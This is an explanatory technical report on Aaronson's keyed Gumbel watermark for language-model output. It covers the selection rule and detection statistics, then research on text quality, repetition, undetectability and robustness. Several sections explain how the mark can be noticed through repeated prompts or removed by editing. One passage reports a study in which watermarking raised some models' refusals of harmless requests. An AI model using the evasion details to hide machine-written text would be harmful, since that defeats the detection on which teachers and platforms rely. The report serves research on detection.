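# Scott Aaronson's 2022 text watermarking scheme at OpenAI

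## What did Aaronson propose at OpenAI in 2022, and what was it for?

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, went on leave to OpenAI in June 2022 and within months had devised a watermark for text written by language models. A model ordinarily uses random numbers to pick its next word. His method replaces them with numbers that look random but are generated from a secret key. Anyone with the key can later test a text for traces of those numbers, and the watermark should be unnoticeable to everyone else.

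The method has no settled name. Aaronson calls it the "Gumbel Softmax Scheme", and other researchers call it Gumbel-max or exponential minimum sampling. This report calls it "the Gumbel watermark" for short. Hendrik Kirchner, an OpenAI engineer, built a working prototype, but the company never released it.

### How a language model picks its words

A language model reads and writes tokens, which may be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. For example, "watermarking" might be a single token or split into "water", "mark" and "ing". In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* (2022), Aaronson said that GPT, OpenAI's family of language models, had a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens.

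At each step, the model takes the text so far and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, producing what is called the next-token distribution. Aaronson told Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, that after "The ball rolls down the", more than 99% of the probability falls on "hill". After "For dinner we had", it would spread over pasta, fish, soup and many other things. Software then samples from the distribution, drawing one token at random according to the probabilities, and adds it to the text before the model starts on the next. Aaronson's method changes only this random draw, which is also why the same prompt can produce a different answer each time.

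Temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 1, the software uses the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures shift probability toward the most likely tokens. At 0.5, for instance, the software squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 100%, which turns 60%, 30% and 10% into roughly 78%, 20% and 2%. At 0, the software always picks the most likely token, so there is no randomness for the scheme to replace.

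Entropy measures how unpredictable the model's next token is. For tokens with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is the sum of −pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, in bits. Two equally likely tokens give 1 bit and four give 2, while a 99-to-1 split gives only 0.08 and certainty gives zero. A watermark needs entropy because it can leave a trace only where more than one token was plausible. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) gives "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" as an example of text with almost no entropy, since a person and a machine will finish it the same way after the first few words.

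The last two ingredients are n-grams and pseudorandom functions. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens. If each word counts as one token, "the ball rolls down the hill" contains two 5-grams, one starting at "the" and one at "ball". A pseudorandom function takes an input such as an n-gram, together with a secret key, and returns a number, say between 0 and 1. "Ball rolls down the hill" might give 0.83 under one key and 0.12 under another, and changing "hill" to "slope" gives a number with no visible relation to either. The numbers look random to anyone without the key, but the same key and n-gram always give the same number, so the key-holder can recompute all the numbers from the text alone.

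In the Gumbel watermark, the software computes a pseudorandom number for the n-gram that each candidate token would complete, then chooses a token based on both that number and the token's probability. To detect the watermark, someone with the key sums a score over the text's n-grams and checks whether the total is unusually high.

### From a blog troll to a prototype

Aaronson (2022) announced the leave in *OpenAI!* on 17 June. He planned to stay for a year but stayed for two. Readers of his blog had asked what would get him to work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. He replied that he would need a technical question he could hope to answer, and Jan Leike of OpenAI saw the exchange and wrote to him. The possible projects he listed in the announcement were learning in environments where a wrong move kills the learner, explaining the outputs of neural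 networks, and having weak systems check strong ones. He did not list watermarking, but he mentioned spambots and propaganda as misuses that already worried people.

Aaronson had the idea in the summer of 2022. He later told Filan that impersonators on his blog were part of what led him to it, because GPT was going to make such impersonation much easier. A blog post from that July is good evidence that he remembers the timing correctly. In *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, dated 21 July, Aaronson (2022) complained that a sophisticated troll had attacked him all week, often while impersonating fellow academics.

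In the autumn, Aaronson realised that he could watermark a model's text without changing its probabilities, by changing only where the randomness came from. This claim sets the scheme apart, and it surprised some of the people he explained it to. The obvious method, he told Filan, is to shift the probabilities slightly to favour certain combinations of words, and one would expect that to make the writing worse.

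He described the project in public that November, in a talk to the effective altruism club at his university. Aaronson posted an edited transcript on 28 November 2022, days before the release of ChatGPT made machine-written homework a subject for every newspaper. Kirchner's prototype already existed. A few hundred tokens seemed to be enough for "a reasonable signal", Aaronson said, and he hoped that OpenAI would build the watermark into future GPT releases. (The first question from the audience was whether the company could wait until May 2026, when the questioner would have graduated.)

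Aaronson gave a much fuller account in his April 2023 podcast with Filan, including the rule for choosing tokens, the formula for the score and the n-gram length then in use, which was five. In August 2023 he linked in *Palate cleanser* to a video and slides of a talk on watermarking at the Simons Institute in Berkeley, a centre for theoretical computer science.

### The misuses he had in mind

In the November lecture, Aaronson first raised academic plagiarism, then mass-produced propaganda. His example was someone filling blogs with seemingly relevant comments supporting Russia's invasion of Ukraine, without needing a building full of trolls to write them. He also worried that people would imitate someone's writing style to incriminate them.

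Aaronson said that most of the harmful uses he could think of require hiding GPT's involvement. A student has to hand in the essay as her own work, and a propagandist needs readers to believe that many different people wrote the comments. If so, a single tool that reveals GPT's involvement would work against most misuse.

Some misuses don't require hiding where the text came from. In the conversation with Filan, Aaronson himself brought up two, bomb-making advice and help with finding security holes in code. On a May 2023 slide in *Reform AI Alignment*, Aaronson (2023) wrote that watermarking addresses "most (?)" near-term misuses of language models, so he seems to have had doubts about the word "most".

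Detection also depends on the length of the text. If it takes a few hundred tokens, a term paper is long enough, but a two-sentence blog comment is not, unless the key-holder can pool many comments from the same source. Catching cheating is therefore the best fit of the three uses, and the one Aaronson has continued to emphasize. In Axios' *AI expert Scott Aaronson on fighting plagiarism* (2025), he began with academic cheating when the interviewer asked what problem he was trying to solve.

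### Why not keep a log, or train a detector?

OpenAI runs its models on its own servers, so it could store all their output and search it for any suspicious text. Aaronson thought this might be necessary in serious criminal cases, but he had two objections to it as a general method.

One was privacy, because a service that tells people whether GPT wrote a text also reveals something about what other customers have been doing with GPT. Filan pointed out that websites check passwords without storing them, by keeping only a hash, a scrambled fingerprint of each password. But a hash matches only an exact copy, and people edit GPT's output or use only part of it. To catch these cases, the service must search for shared snippets, and Aaronson replied that it then starts to reveal how others were using the model. A reader of his blog suggested in 2026 that a company could cut its outputs into chunks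 and store a hash of each. This would handle excerpts, but an outsider could still test guesses about what somebody had generated, and light edits in every chunk would defeat it.

His other objection was that some texts have only one likely form. If GPT has ever listed the first hundred prime numbers, the list is in the log, and anyone who writes it out by hand will produce a false match. Watermarking doesn't work on such a list either, because the text has almost no entropy, but the detector finds nothing unusual and so doesn't report a false match.

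The other alternative was a classifier, a model that learns from examples to tell human from machine writing. Edward Tian, then an undergraduate at Princeton, had released one called GPTZero. Aaronson recalled that so many teachers tried it that the server crashed. OpenAI published its own classifier on 31 January 2023, with Kirchner and Aaronson among the four authors. The company had fine-tuned a language model on pairs of human and machine texts about the same topic. On the podcast, Aaronson mistakenly calls this classifier "DetectGPT", which is the name of a different method.

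According to OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023), the classifier caught 26% of machine-written texts in a difficult English test set and wrongly flagged 9% of the human-written ones. At these rates, if ten essays in a batch of a hundred were machine-written, the classifier would flag two or three of them and about eight of the ninety human-written ones, so about three in four flags would be wrong. OpenAI warned against relying on the tool for decisions, called it very unreliable on texts under 1,000 characters, and withdrew it on 20 July 2023 because of its low accuracy.

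Aaronson told Filan that a language model's whole purpose is to predict what a person would write, so he expected any given classifier to do worse as models improve. Its makers would have to keep improving it just to maintain its accuracy.

Classifiers have since done better than this argument suggests. In *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*, from August 2026, Aaronson wrote that he mainly sends colleagues who suspect cheating to Pangram, a detector that does not use watermarks. A commenter on the post quoted an explanation that GPT-2 and GPT-3 approximated the range of human writing and were the hardest models to detect, while later training has given models strong preferences that show in their prose. If that is right, Aaronson's prediction was based on a mistaken assumption that better models would write more like people. Another commenter complained that Pangram had marked parts of a children's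 book by the commenter's wife as machine-written.

In principle, the watermark still has one advantage over a classifier, because its false-positive rate can be calculated from the properties of random numbers. A classifier's rate is measured on sample texts and can change when the writing is unlike those samples, a limitation OpenAI listed for its own classifier.

### A scheme without a paper

Aaronson promised a paper on the scheme but never published one. He told Filan in April 2023 that he was working on it, and the slides from that May describe it as "in preparation". In 2026 he explained that by the time he sat down to write it, the field seemed to have absorbed the scheme and moved on.

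So researchers cite informal sources. *MarkLLM* (2024), an open-source toolkit for text watermarks, cites a file of lecture slides. *Selective Disclosure Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the address of Aaronson's blog. *Watermarking Notes*, a technical summary by another author, lists the method as "unpublished" and refers readers to the Simons talk.

The rule and the score are simple enough to state in a conversation, and others have written them up and checked them. Some details stayed unexplained for a while. Aaronson's 2022 lecture mentioned that the Euler–Mascheroni constant appears in the proof, and in August 2026 a reader of his blog was still asking why. Another reader answered with an explanation from ChatGPT. Outsiders can't check Aaronson's remarks that the prototype worked "pretty well" and needed a few hundred tokens, because they come without test texts,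 error rates or the name of the model.

### Was it the first?

In the 2026 post, Aaronson calls his scheme "as far as I know, the first LLM [large language model] watermarking proposal". The claim is plausible if read narrowly, but the general idea is at least eleven years older than his scheme.

Venugopal, Uszkoreit and colleagues described a way to mark machine translations in *Watermarking the Outputs of Structured Prediction* (2011). Most of them worked at Google, and they worried that translation systems, which learn from text on the web, would increasingly learn from their own output. About half of the Tagalog–English material they had collected came from pages with automatic translation modules. Their method is to generate 100 alternative translations of each sentence, use a secret hash function to turn each one into a string of ones and zeros, and publish one with an excess of ones.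 Ordinary text should hash to about as many ones as zeros, so a simple statistical test can detect the mark in a document, with a false-positive rate that the tester chooses in advance.

To make the mark survive small edits, Venugopal and colleagues hashed runs of three to five words instead of whole sentences. Their method already had much of the Gumbel watermark: the secret function, the short runs of words, the choice among acceptable alternatives, and a test that needs only the text and the secret. But they chose between finished sentences, and their watermark reduced quality. On French, with a small permitted loss on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, they caught 85% of marked text by hashing whole sentences and 77% by hashing the shorter runs. Aaronson's method works inside the sampling of each token and, he argues, doesn't reduce quality.

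The aim of marking a language model's output also predates 2022. *Adversarial Watermarking Transformer* (2020) proposed hiding data in text as a step towards watermarking the output of text generators, including commercial ones that users can access only through a company's interface.

Aaronson was the first to announce a watermark of this kind for large language models, but other proposals followed within months. In January 2023, Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland published a complete method, with a statistical test and public code, that raises the probabilities of a pseudorandom set of "green" tokens. Aaronson's lecture had been online for about two months, but in it he gave the rule for choosing the next token only for the special case of equally probable tokens, and called the general case "a little more technical". He explained the general rule to Filan in April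 and said that others had independently rediscovered some of the same ideas while he was writing his paper.

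## How does the scheme pick words, and how is its mark detected?

The Gumbel watermark needs a rule that favours tokens with high pseudorandom numbers but still picks each token with exactly the probability the model assigns it. In the AXRP (2023) interview with Filan, Aaronson described finding the rule as a calculus problem in which he wrote down the properties he wanted and worked backwards.

### Choosing a token

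Suppose the text so far is "For dinner we had", and the model gives "pasta" a probability of 50%, "fish" 30% and "soup" 20%. Each candidate i has a probability pᵢ from the model (after any temperature adjustment) and a pseudorandom number rᵢ for the 5-gram made up of the last four tokens and the candidate. The server picks the candidate with the largest rᵢ^(1/pᵢ).

| Candidate | Probability p | Number r | r^(1/p) |
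|---|---|---|---|
| pasta | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| fish | 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| soup | 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.17 |

The scheme picks "fish", although "pasta" was more likely, because 0.90 is a high number. The exponent is 2 for "pasta" and 5 for "soup". Raising a number below 1 to a higher power shrinks it more, which puts less likely words at a disadvantage. To beat "fish" here, "pasta" would have needed a number above 0.84 and "soup" one above 0.93.

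A short proof shows that this handicap is exactly right. It assumes that the r's are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, as they appear to be without the key. The value of token i is defined as rᵢ^(1/pᵢ).

- The value of token i is below x exactly when rᵢ is below x^pᵢ, which happens with probability x^pᵢ. Its probability density at x is therefore pᵢ·x^(pᵢ−1).
- The values of all the other tokens are below x with probability x^(1−pᵢ), because their probabilities add up to 1 − pᵢ.
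- The density for token i winning with value x is the product, pᵢ·x^(pᵢ−1)·x^(1−pᵢ) = pᵢ.

The x terms cancel, and integrating from 0 to 1 gives pᵢ, so the scheme picks token i with probability exactly pᵢ. The scheme is therefore distortion-free for a single token, meaning it leaves the model's probabilities unchanged when averaged over keys.

*Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues, 2023) proves the same result using what Goldwasser, in *Watermarking Large Language Models*, calls an exponential race. Each token finishes the race at time −ln(rᵢ)/pᵢ, so the token with the largest rᵢ^(1/pᵢ) finishes first. These times are exponentially distributed with rate pᵢ, so each token wins with probability pᵢ.

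The name "Gumbel" comes from another way of writing the rule. The token with the smallest −ln(rᵢ)/pᵢ also has the largest ln pᵢ − ln(−ln rᵢ). If r is uniform, −ln(−ln r) follows the Gumbel distribution, which statisticians use to model extremes. So the rule adds Gumbel noise to the logarithm of each probability and picks the token with the largest total. In the dinner example, the totals are −0.02 for "pasta", 1.05 for "fish" and −0.58 for "soup". Sampling this way was already standard in machine learning, and Aaronson's contribution was to generate the noise from a key.

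Li, Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, considered all rules that compute a value for each token from its own p and r and pick the token with the largest value. Among the rules that remain valid when two tokens are merged into one, Aaronson's is essentially the only one that preserves the probabilities.

### Computing the detection score

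To test a text, the key-holder splits it into tokens, recomputes r for each 5-gram, and adds up ln(1/(1−r)). "Fish", with r = 0.90, contributes ln(1/0.10) = 2.30. An r of 0.5 would contribute 0.69, and an r of 0.99 would contribute 4.61. The average contribution in unmarked text is 1. Because the score is a sum, the key-holder can also compute it for separate passages, and Aaronson suggested in his lecture that this could show which parts of a long text came from GPT.

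Calculating the score requires neither the prompt nor the model, because the score doesn't use the model's probabilities. This matters in practice because, as Li and colleagues point out, even someone with full access to the model usually can't recover those probabilities without the prompt.

The detector can't tell whether the model had several plausible next tokens or only one. It counts "hill" after "The ball rolls down the" like any other token, which adds noise and almost no evidence. Fernandez and colleagues worked out the best score for a detector that knows the model's probabilities. This score gave much stronger evidence than Aaronson's on unedited text, but any edit made it no stronger than Aaronson's, or weaker, because the model's probabilities depend on all the preceding words.

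The key-holder can calculate how unmarked text will score without knowing anything about the writer. Someone without the key chooses words without regard to r, so the r values are uniform whatever the style or subject. The chance that ln(1/(1−r)) exceeds s is then e^(−s), which is the exponential distribution with mean 1 and variance 1. The sum of T independent scores follows the Gamma distribution with shape T, which has mean T and standard deviation √T.

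The key-holder chooses a false-positive rate, which is the share of unmarked texts that will be wrongly flagged, and looks up the score threshold that gives that rate. For 100 tokens, one unmarked text in 100,000 will score above 148.5.

Aaronson told Filan that the totals are roughly normal, which is true for long texts. But the Gamma distribution has a fatter upper tail, and the difference matters when someone's degree depends on the result. A score of 150 on 100 tokens is five standard deviations above the mean. The chance of a score at least that high is about one in 3.5 million under the normal curve, but about one in 170,000 under the Gamma distribution. Fernandez and colleagues ran detectors on 100,000 Wikipedia passages with ten different keys, and tests based on the normal curve flagged far more passages than they should have. When they used exact formulas and counted each repeated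 n-gram only once, the error rates matched the predictions.

### How much the watermark raises the score

The simplest case is a choice among k equally likely tokens. All the exponents are the same, so the scheme picks the token with the highest r, and that token's score is the largest of k exponential variables. The average score is the k-th harmonic number, H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k, which is 1.5 for two tokens and about 2.08 for four.

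Unequal probabilities give the same formula with a fractional k. The proof above showed that the winning value x is uniform, whichever token wins. If the winner has probability p, its number is r = x^p, so the chance that r is at most u is u^(1/p). The largest of k uniform numbers has the same distribution with k in place of 1/p. A winner with probability 0.3 thus behaves like the best of 3⅓ tokens. Its average score is

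∫₀¹ −ln(1−u) · (1/p) · u^(1/p−1) du = ∫₀¹ (1 − u^(1/p)) / (1−u) du = H(1/p),

where the middle step is integration by parts. If 1/p is a whole number k, the fraction in the second integral equals 1 + u + … + u^(k−1), which integrates to the ordinary harmonic number. For other values, the integral defines H.

The scheme picks token i with probability pᵢ, so the expected score per marked token is Σ pᵢ·H(1/pᵢ). In the dinner example, this is 1.78, compared with 1 for unmarked text.

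The formula also accounts for the constants in Aaronson's lecture. The extended harmonic number H(z) equals ψ(z+1) + γ, where ψ is the digamma function and γ, about 0.577, is the Euler–Mascheroni constant. The other constant, π²/6, is the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …. It appears in the slope of H at 1, which is π²/6 − 1, or about 0.645, and measures how fast the expected score rises as a token's probability falls below 1. Fernandez and colleagues also show that the variance of a marked token's score, given its probability, is at most π²/6. Aaronson's own proof may take a different route, but calculating this average and its spread involves the digamma function and both constants.

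The detector needs much more text when entropy is low. If every token is an even choice between two options, the watermark raises the expected score per token from 1 to 1.5. Over 100 tokens, the expected total rises from 100 to 150, an increase of five standard deviations. If every choice is 99-to-1, the watermark adds only about 0.048 per token, and an increase of five standard deviations takes about 10,700 tokens.

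The figure of five standard deviations describes the average marked text, and half of such texts score lower. With the threshold at 148.5, the detector would catch only a little over half of the 100-token texts in the even case. At 200 tokens, the threshold is about 266 and the average marked text scores 300, so the detector would miss only 1% or 2%.

### How many tokens are enough

Aaronson proved more generally that the number of tokens needed for detection grows at most in proportion to log(1/α) divided by the square of the average entropy per token, where α is the error probability the key-holder will accept.

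The expected lift over T tokens is at least 0.645·T times the average entropy (in natural-log units), while the random variation grows only with √T. For the lift to stand out, √T must be large compared with one over the entropy, so the required length grows with the inverse square of the entropy. Halving the entropy therefore quadruples the required length, while reducing the error rate from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles it.

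Aaronson said the prototype needed "a few hundred tokens". If he had a lift of five standard deviations in mind, 300 tokens would require a lift of about 0.29 per token, a bit more than half the lift from an even choice. That is plausible for ordinary prose, which mixes free and forced choices. Li and colleagues recorded nearly 5,000 next-token distributions from ChatGPT-3.5. The most likely token had a probability above 0.99 in about 30% of them, and above 0.82 in 57%.

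Fernandez and colleagues tested detection more directly on Guanaco-7B, a small chat model. Using 5-grams and a false-positive rate of one in 100,000, they detected 71% of watermarked answers at temperature 1 and 43% at temperature 0.8. The answers averaged only about 150 scorable tokens. Aaronson's figure looks reasonable next to these results, at least for text generated at a fairly high temperature.

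### Why five tokens?

Filan asked Aaronson about extreme values of n. If n were 1, the watermark would amount to a fixed list of favourite words, which people might notice. If n were 500, nobody could detect the watermark in a 20-token excerpt. Aaronson gave no formula, but replied that n should be smaller than the typical distance between edits and otherwise as large as possible, so that the watermark is hard to notice.

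A larger n makes the watermark easier to remove by editing, because changing one token spoils every n-gram that contains it. If an editor replaces every tenth token, half of the 5-grams survive, compared with 80% of the 2-grams. Losing half the lift means the detector needs about four times as much text. When Fernandez and colleagues randomly replaced about 30% of tokens, detection at temperature 1 fell from 71% to 6% with 5-grams, and from 66% to 20% with 2-grams. With short n-grams, though, the same few tokens keep coming up and produce the same numbers each time, and Fernandez and colleagues saw this push the model into repeating itself.

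Accounts differ slightly on how many earlier tokens the scheme uses. In the interview, r belongs to the n-gram that ends in the candidate token, so n = 5 means four earlier tokens. Li and colleagues describe five, as does Goldwasser.

### Better detectors for the same text

The score is not used to generate the text, so anyone with the key can replace it, even for texts already in circulation. Several researchers have looked for a better score, and the 99-to-1 case shows why there is room for improvement.

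When one token has a 99% probability and another has 1%, the likelier token's number is almost uniform if it wins, so it provides very little evidence of the mark. If the 1% token wins, its number is typically around 0.993. Numbers above 0.99 are therefore about 1.6 times as common in marked text as in unmarked text, and they provide nearly all the evidence. Aaronson's score gives a winning 1% token about 5 points, which the variation in the scores of the other 99 tokens in every hundred can easily hide.

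*Refined Detection for Gumbel Watermarking* (Lattimore, 2026) replaces ln(1/(1−r)) with 1/√(1−r), which grows much faster near 1. The token at 0.993 now gets about 12 points, while one at 0.5 gets 1.4. A cap based on the text's length and the permitted error stops a single token that scores high by chance from deciding the result.

Lattimore, of Google DeepMind, proves that for a choice with probabilities 1−β and β, the new test needs a number of tokens proportional to log(T)·log(1/α)/(β(1−β)), where T is the length of the text. Going from 99-to-1 to 999-to-1 choices multiplies the required length by about ten, ignoring the slowly growing log(T), while Aaronson's bound grows about fiftyfold. Lattimore also argues that for any test that sums scores with thin tails, like Aaronson's or the one for Google's SynthID-Text, the required length must depend on the inverse square of the entropy.

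The new test is also nearly optimal in a broader sense. Lattimore proves a lower limit on the number of tokens that any detector without access to the model needs to detect any watermark that preserves each token's probability, and the new test comes within logarithmic factors of that limit. The proof assumes that the next-token distributions are independent draws from a single source, and that this source treats all tokens in the vocabulary alike. The second assumption represents the detector having no information about the model. Real language satisfies neither assumption, since "the" is far more common than "fish" and each word affects the next.

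In brief trials, Lattimore's test beat Aaronson's on artificial examples built to match the theory, but did slightly worse on real language. Lattimore suspects the extra logarithmic factor or the constants as the cause. In theory, Aaronson's bound is better for text in which most tokens are forced and an occasional one is an even choice. Such text is arguably closer to real prose than text made up entirely of 99-to-1 choices. Lattimore suggests running both tests, or using a model that takes little compute to guess which tokens were forced and giving them less weight.

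Li and colleagues had earlier found a different kind of optimum. They assume that no token's probability exceeds 1−Δ, and derive the score that does best on long texts in the worst case the assumption allows. For Δ below one half, it is

ln( r^(Δ/(1−Δ)) + r^((1−Δ)/Δ) ).

This is the log-likelihood ratio for a choice between two tokens with probabilities 1−Δ and Δ, the hardest case to detect. Aaronson's score is less efficient by this measure, though it beats the simpler score ln r when Δ is between 0.001 and about 0.178. The key-holder must choose Δ without knowing the model's probabilities, and real text always includes some tokens that break the assumption. *Optimal Detection for Language Watermarks with Pseudorandom Collision* (2025) extends the search for optimal scores to texts with repeated pseudorandom numbers.

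The clearest gains on real text come from older statistical tests. In *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection*, He, Shang and colleagues (2025) tried eight tests that compare the whole distribution of the r's with a uniform one, instead of adding up a score. They generated text with three open models, the largest with 13 billion parameters. At temperature 0.3 and 400 tokens, the best existing detector missed 15.1% of watermarked texts, while the eight tests missed between 2.9% and 10.7%. At 200 tokens, only one of the eight did better than the best existing detector.

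Much of the gain at low temperature comes from models repeating themselves more, which repeats some of the r's and pulls their distribution away from uniform. He and colleagues also report that the tests wrongly flagged 0.4% to 1.5% of human-written texts. At those rates, a university that checks 10,000 honest essays would make 40 to 150 false accusations, so the results don't show how well the tests would work at a threshold strict enough for catching cheats.

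## Do its claims about quality, secrecy and robustness hold?

Aaronson claims that his watermark does not reduce the quality of the text and that nobody without the key will notice it. Both claims hold as long as every token gets fresh pseudorandom numbers, but they partly fail when an n-gram repeats, because the scheme then reuses the same numbers. His claim about robustness is more modest. The watermark survives light editing, but anyone determined to remove it can.

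### Does the watermark make the writing worse?

The selection rule picks each token with exactly the probability the model gives it, so on average it doesn't shift the text towards better or worse words. Kirchenbauer and colleagues' method does change the probabilities, by raising those of a set of "green" tokens that depends on the preceding tokens. At one commonly tested setting, a quarter of the vocabulary is green, and the software multiplies the weight of each green token by about 7.4 before rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1. If two tokens have probabilities of 90% and 10%, the less likely one is then chosen about 15% of the time, averaged over all possible green sets, so the text contains more of the model's second choices.

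*GumbelSoft* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) measured the difference using perplexity, which is higher when a text is less predictable to a language model. When Llama 2, an open model from Meta, continued passages of web text, perplexity was 11.6 without a watermark, 11.0 with Aaronson's and 14.2 with Kirchenbauer's. For a chat version of the model answering questions, the figures were 1.98, 1.99 and 2.08.

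In August 2026, after Anthropic announced a watermark for its model Claude, John Gruber attacked the whole idea on Daring Fireball, his blog about Apple. Readers quoted his argument in the comments under Aaronson's post. Gruber could not see how word choice could carry a detectable signal without affecting the meaning, and thought advocates would show examples if it could. Aaronson replied that there was no original text to damage, because the original was "only ever a cloud of probabilities" until the software sampled from it. Another commenter noted that Gruber had linked to an explanation based on a method like Kirchenbauer's, against which the complaint would be partly fair.

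Gruber is right that a marked answer usually differs from the one the model would have written with other random numbers. But two unmarked answers to the same prompt differ in the same way, and neither is the "real" one. If the model gives "4" a probability of 99.99% after "2+2=", the scheme also picks it 99.99% of the time, despite one commenter's joke that a watermark would turn "2+2=4" into "2+2=5".

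### What happens when an n-gram repeats?

The proof that the scheme preserves the model's probabilities assumes new random numbers for each token. In practice, the numbers depend only on the key and the n-gram, so if the same four tokens come up again, the scheme will probably choose the same fifth token. That token becomes part of the next n-gram, so the text can fall into a loop. *HeavyWater and SimplexWater* (Tsur, Long and colleagues, 2025) calls generating good enough random numbers a practical challenge for all existing watermarks, including its own.

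In *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models*, Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues (2023) tested for repetition by asking Alpaca-7B, a small chat model, for lists, such as 20 ideas for the title of a paper on watermarking. Every item in a list follows the same comma or line break, so when the watermark's pseudorandom numbers depended on only the previous token, the model got stuck repeating itself. When they depended on the previous four tokens, which matches the 5-grams Aaronson described, the lists were much better but still sometimes noticeably repetitive. The researchers judged repetition by reading samples, not by counting.

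Whole answers repeat for the same reason. Once the key and the prompt are fixed, nothing random is left, so a user who asks the same question again gets the same answer, word for word. Fu and colleagues ran 20 prompts 50 times each and got no variety.

The simplest remedy is to ignore the key for some tokens and choose them with true randomness. One different token early on changes the n-grams that follow, so the rest of the answer diverges. The probabilities stay exact, but the tokens chosen without the key carry no watermark. Another remedy is to shift the pseudorandom numbers by a random number of places for each answer, but the detector must then try every possible shift.

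Fu and colleagues' own proposal, GumbelSoft, adds Gumbel noise to the logarithms of the probabilities as usual, but then draws at random among the tokens with the highest totals instead of always taking the highest. The other top tokens also tend to have high numbers, so the watermark remains detectable. The table compares the remedies at settings that give about the same variety, using 100 tokens of each answer from the chat model.

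| Method | Similarity between answers (1 = identical) | Chance that a marked text outscores an unmarked one | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scheme | 1.00 | 0.905 | 1.99 |
| True randomness for 40% of tokens | 0.68 | 0.816 | 2.00 |
| Random shift of up to 200 places | 0.69 | 0.644 | 1.98 |
| GumbelSoft (temperature 0.5) | 0.68 | 0.912 | 2.22 |

GumbelSoft keeps the watermark as strong as before but raises perplexity by 12%. The extra random draw has much the same effect as a slightly higher temperature, so GumbelSoft picks unlikely tokens more often than sampling from the model's probabilities would.

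Verma, Phan and Trivedi (2025), in *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models*, found larger effects when they tested how models behave. They gave models with and without watermarking harmful requests, harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process, and questions that invite false answers. With the Gumbel watermark, truthfulness scores fell for all four main models, though less than with Kirchenbauer's method. Phi-3-Mini's refusals of harmless requests rose by 43.5%. Qwen2-7B's fell by 9.1%, but its unsafe answers rose by 3.9%. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral-7B refused harmless requests about as often as before.

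These results may still be consistent with the proof, because the scheme preserves every probability only on average over keys, and a company uses one key at a time. Chat prompts usually end with the same few tokens, which mark the start of the model's turn, so the first token of every answer may get the same pseudorandom numbers. If the word that starts a refusal happens to have a high number, the model will refuse more often on every subject. Another key could have the opposite effect. This would explain why the models moved in different directions, though not why all four became less truthful. Leaving the first few tokens unmarked may be a simple fix.

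Verma and colleagues' remedy is to generate two to four marked answers and have a second model, trained to score answers, pick the best. This brought truthfulness and safety back to the unmarked level or above. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the share of marked texts that the detector missed rose only from 2.5% to 3.3%. The method needs a randomised version of the scheme, because the original would produce the same answer every time. Generating several answers also takes more computation. Picking the best of several answers would improve an unmarked model too, so the recovery doesn't show that the watermark itself is harmless.

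### Can anyone notice it without the key?

Cryptographers call a watermark undetectable if no efficient test can tell the marked model from the unmarked one, even when the tester chooses the prompts and collects many answers. Aaronson's scheme fails this standard because the marked model repeats its answer when given the same prompt. If a tester sends a prompt with two equally likely answers 20 times, the marked model will give the same answer every time, which an unmarked model would do in only about one in 500,000 such tests.

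Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023), in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, understood Aaronson's guarantee to hold only if no two outputs share a run of tokens of a certain length. Someone who sees a few answers on different subjects is therefore unlikely to notice the watermark, but someone looking for it can find it.

Christ and colleagues close this gap by delaying the watermark:

1. The software starts each answer with true randomness. After each choice, it adds −log₂ p to a running total, where p is the probability of what it chose. The total measures how unpredictable the opening has been.
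2. When the total reaches a set threshold, the software stores the opening as a seed.
3. From then on, the pseudorandom numbers depend on the key, the seed and the position in the text, instead of the last few tokens.

In slides about the work, Christ and colleagues show an essay on music and mathematics with a 40-bit seed. Any particular 40-bit opening has a probability of less than one in a trillion, so two answers will hardly ever share a seed. A large service would need a higher threshold, because a repeat is no longer unlikely among a million answers to one prompt. An answer too predictable to reach the threshold stays unmarked, so the test with two equally likely answers reveals nothing.

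The detector has no record of where the opening ended, so it tries every possible endpoint. A second version of the scheme starts a new seed whenever enough entropy has built up, which allows detection from an excerpt.

This secrecy means the detector needs more text. The software writes each token as a string of bits, about 17 for GPT-4's vocabulary, and marks them one at a time. Every bit adds random variation to the score, even bits that the model's probabilities fully determine. If each token is an even choice between two options, raising the score by five standard deviations takes nearly 900 tokens, compared with 100 for Aaronson's scheme. Shorter codes for common tokens would narrow the gap.

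The mark is also fragile, because changing one word of a seed changes all the numbers that depend on it. Kuditipudi and colleagues estimated how many tokens each seed would need to avoid repeats across just ten 100-token answers from Alpaca. With seeds that long, the watermark could not survive if more than about 10% of the text's tokens were replaced.

Kuditipudi and colleagues instead take the numbers from a long fixed sequence that the generator and the detector share. Each answer starts at a random place in the sequence and uses one entry per token. The software can still pick tokens by Aaronson's rule, but a repeated phrase now gets new numbers, so the model no longer gets stuck when it writes a list. To detect the watermark, the key-holder looks for the part of the sequence that best matches the text, allowing for inserted and deleted words.

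The weakness is the list's limited length. Kuditipudi and colleagues consider 256 entries enough in practice, but a prompt then has at most 256 different answers, and a user who repeats the prompt will probably get a duplicate answer within about 20 tries. To hide the mark from someone who collects answers, the list has to grow with the square of the number of answers. Ten answers of 100 tokens need more than about 10,000 entries, and a million such answers would need more than 100 trillion. Detection time grows in proportion to the list's length, and with 10,000 entries, a laptop took about three seconds to compute one score.

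Researchers have since looked for watermarks with fewer of these drawbacks. Golowich and Moitra (2024) aimed for one that is undetectable and survives edits to a constant fraction of the text. Wang and Shang (2025), in *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata*, offer a practical scheme with more varied output and faster detection, and a theoretical one that is undetectable under standard kinds of cryptographic assumptions.

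### How much editing does it survive?

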